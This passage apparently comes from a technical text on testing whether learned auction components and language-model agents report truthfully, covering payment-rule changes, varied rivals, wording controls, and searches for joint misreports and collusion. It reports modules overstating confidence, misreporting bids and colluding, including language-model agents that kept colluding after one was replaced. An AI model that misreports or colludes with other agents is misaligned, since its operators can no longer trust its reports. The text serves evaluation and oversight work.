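The designer can test whether the payoff causes the component's reports by changing the payment rule and retraining the component from the same starting parameters. Against one rival whose bids are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a component with value 0.6 should learn to bid 0.6 in a second-price auction and 0.3 in a first-price one. If its bids change this way, its truthful bids in the second-price auction are at least partly due to the payment rule.

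If the module keeps bidding 0.6 under first-price rules, something other than the auction's incentives explains its truthful bids. It may have started out bidding truthfully and received too little training signal to change. This possibility matters whenever engineers first train modules to bid their values, as Kohring and colleagues did.

The designer can also remove one suspected benefit, such as the reward for being selected, and retrain. If the component then stops overstating its confidence, that benefit was in effect an incentive to overstate. If the overstatement remains, the designer should look for another benefit or a habit from earlier training. The designer needs several runs under each rule, because even two runs under the same rule may end differently.

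Some experiments have already varied the payoff this way. Tan and colleagues changed the weight on the Brier score, and Banchio and Skrzypacz gradually changed the payment rule for their Q-learners. In both cases, the learned behavior changed with the rule.

### Varying the rivals

A misreport may persist only because it never lowers the bidder's payoff, as when a module with value 0.6 bids 0.9 against a rival that always bids 0.3. If the designer enters a rival bid of 0.75, the module still wins but pays 0.15 more than its value.

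The designer can therefore resume training with rival bids spread over the whole range. If the module's bid moves towards 0.6, the rule rewards truthful bidding and the earlier training lacked the necessary signal. If the bid stays at 0.9 despite the losses, the cause may be too low a learning rate, parameters shared across values, or a benefit outside the auction. A module that already bids 0.6 and stays there passes a harder test than before, because misreports would now have reduced its payoff.

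In Kolumbus and Nisan's study, the losing bidders' values were fixed, while in Feng and colleagues' study, bidders' values kept changing. The contrast supports this approach, but the studies also had different starting conditions, so they don't show how quickly new rivals would correct a neural module that had already settled on a misreport.

### Changing payoffs after training

Another test is to freeze the component's parameters and change the payoff rule. If the component's inputs contain no information about the change, its reports should stay the same. A consistent change in its reports would suggest that its inputs do contain information about the new payoffs, perhaps through the prices it observes.

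A language model can also read a description of the new rule. If its reports stay the same, the operators can't rely on the new payoffs to keep it honest. If its reports change, it may be reacting to the wording of the description rather than to the payoffs. To tell which, the operators can run a control that changes the wording but keeps the payoffs the same.

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini adapted correctly when the payoffs changed. Claude Sonnet 5 failed the control for wording when Zhu and colleagues described a second-price auction using a "price to win". A designer who had tested Claude Sonnet 5 only with the standard description would have concluded that it bid truthfully in second-price auctions.

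### Looking for joint deviations

Regret, as defined here, allows only one participant to change its report, so it can be zero even when two modules would gain by misreporting together, as in the earlier VCG example where modules 2 and 3 both overstated their values for option B.

A designer can look for opportunities to collude by searching over the reports of several modules at once and measuring their combined payoff. A gain shows that the rules are open to collusion, but not that the modules collude. Finding no gain is weak evidence of safety, because a joint search has even more reports to cover than an individual one, and ten modules form 1,013 groups of two or more to check.

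To test whether modules collude, the designer can first compare their combined payoff with what they would get by reporting truthfully. If misreporting doesn't raise the combined payoff, the modules may share an error from the same faulty data rather than collude. The designer can also replace one module's report with its true type. If another module would then do better by reporting truthfully, its misreport benefited it only because the first module also misreported.

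Researchers have run similar interventions in ordinary markets. Calvano and colleagues made one pricing algorithm cut its price to see how the other would respond, and the *Sticky Collusion* experiments replaced one language-model agent. Collusion continued after that replacement, so a designer who replaces one module should also keep observing the others.
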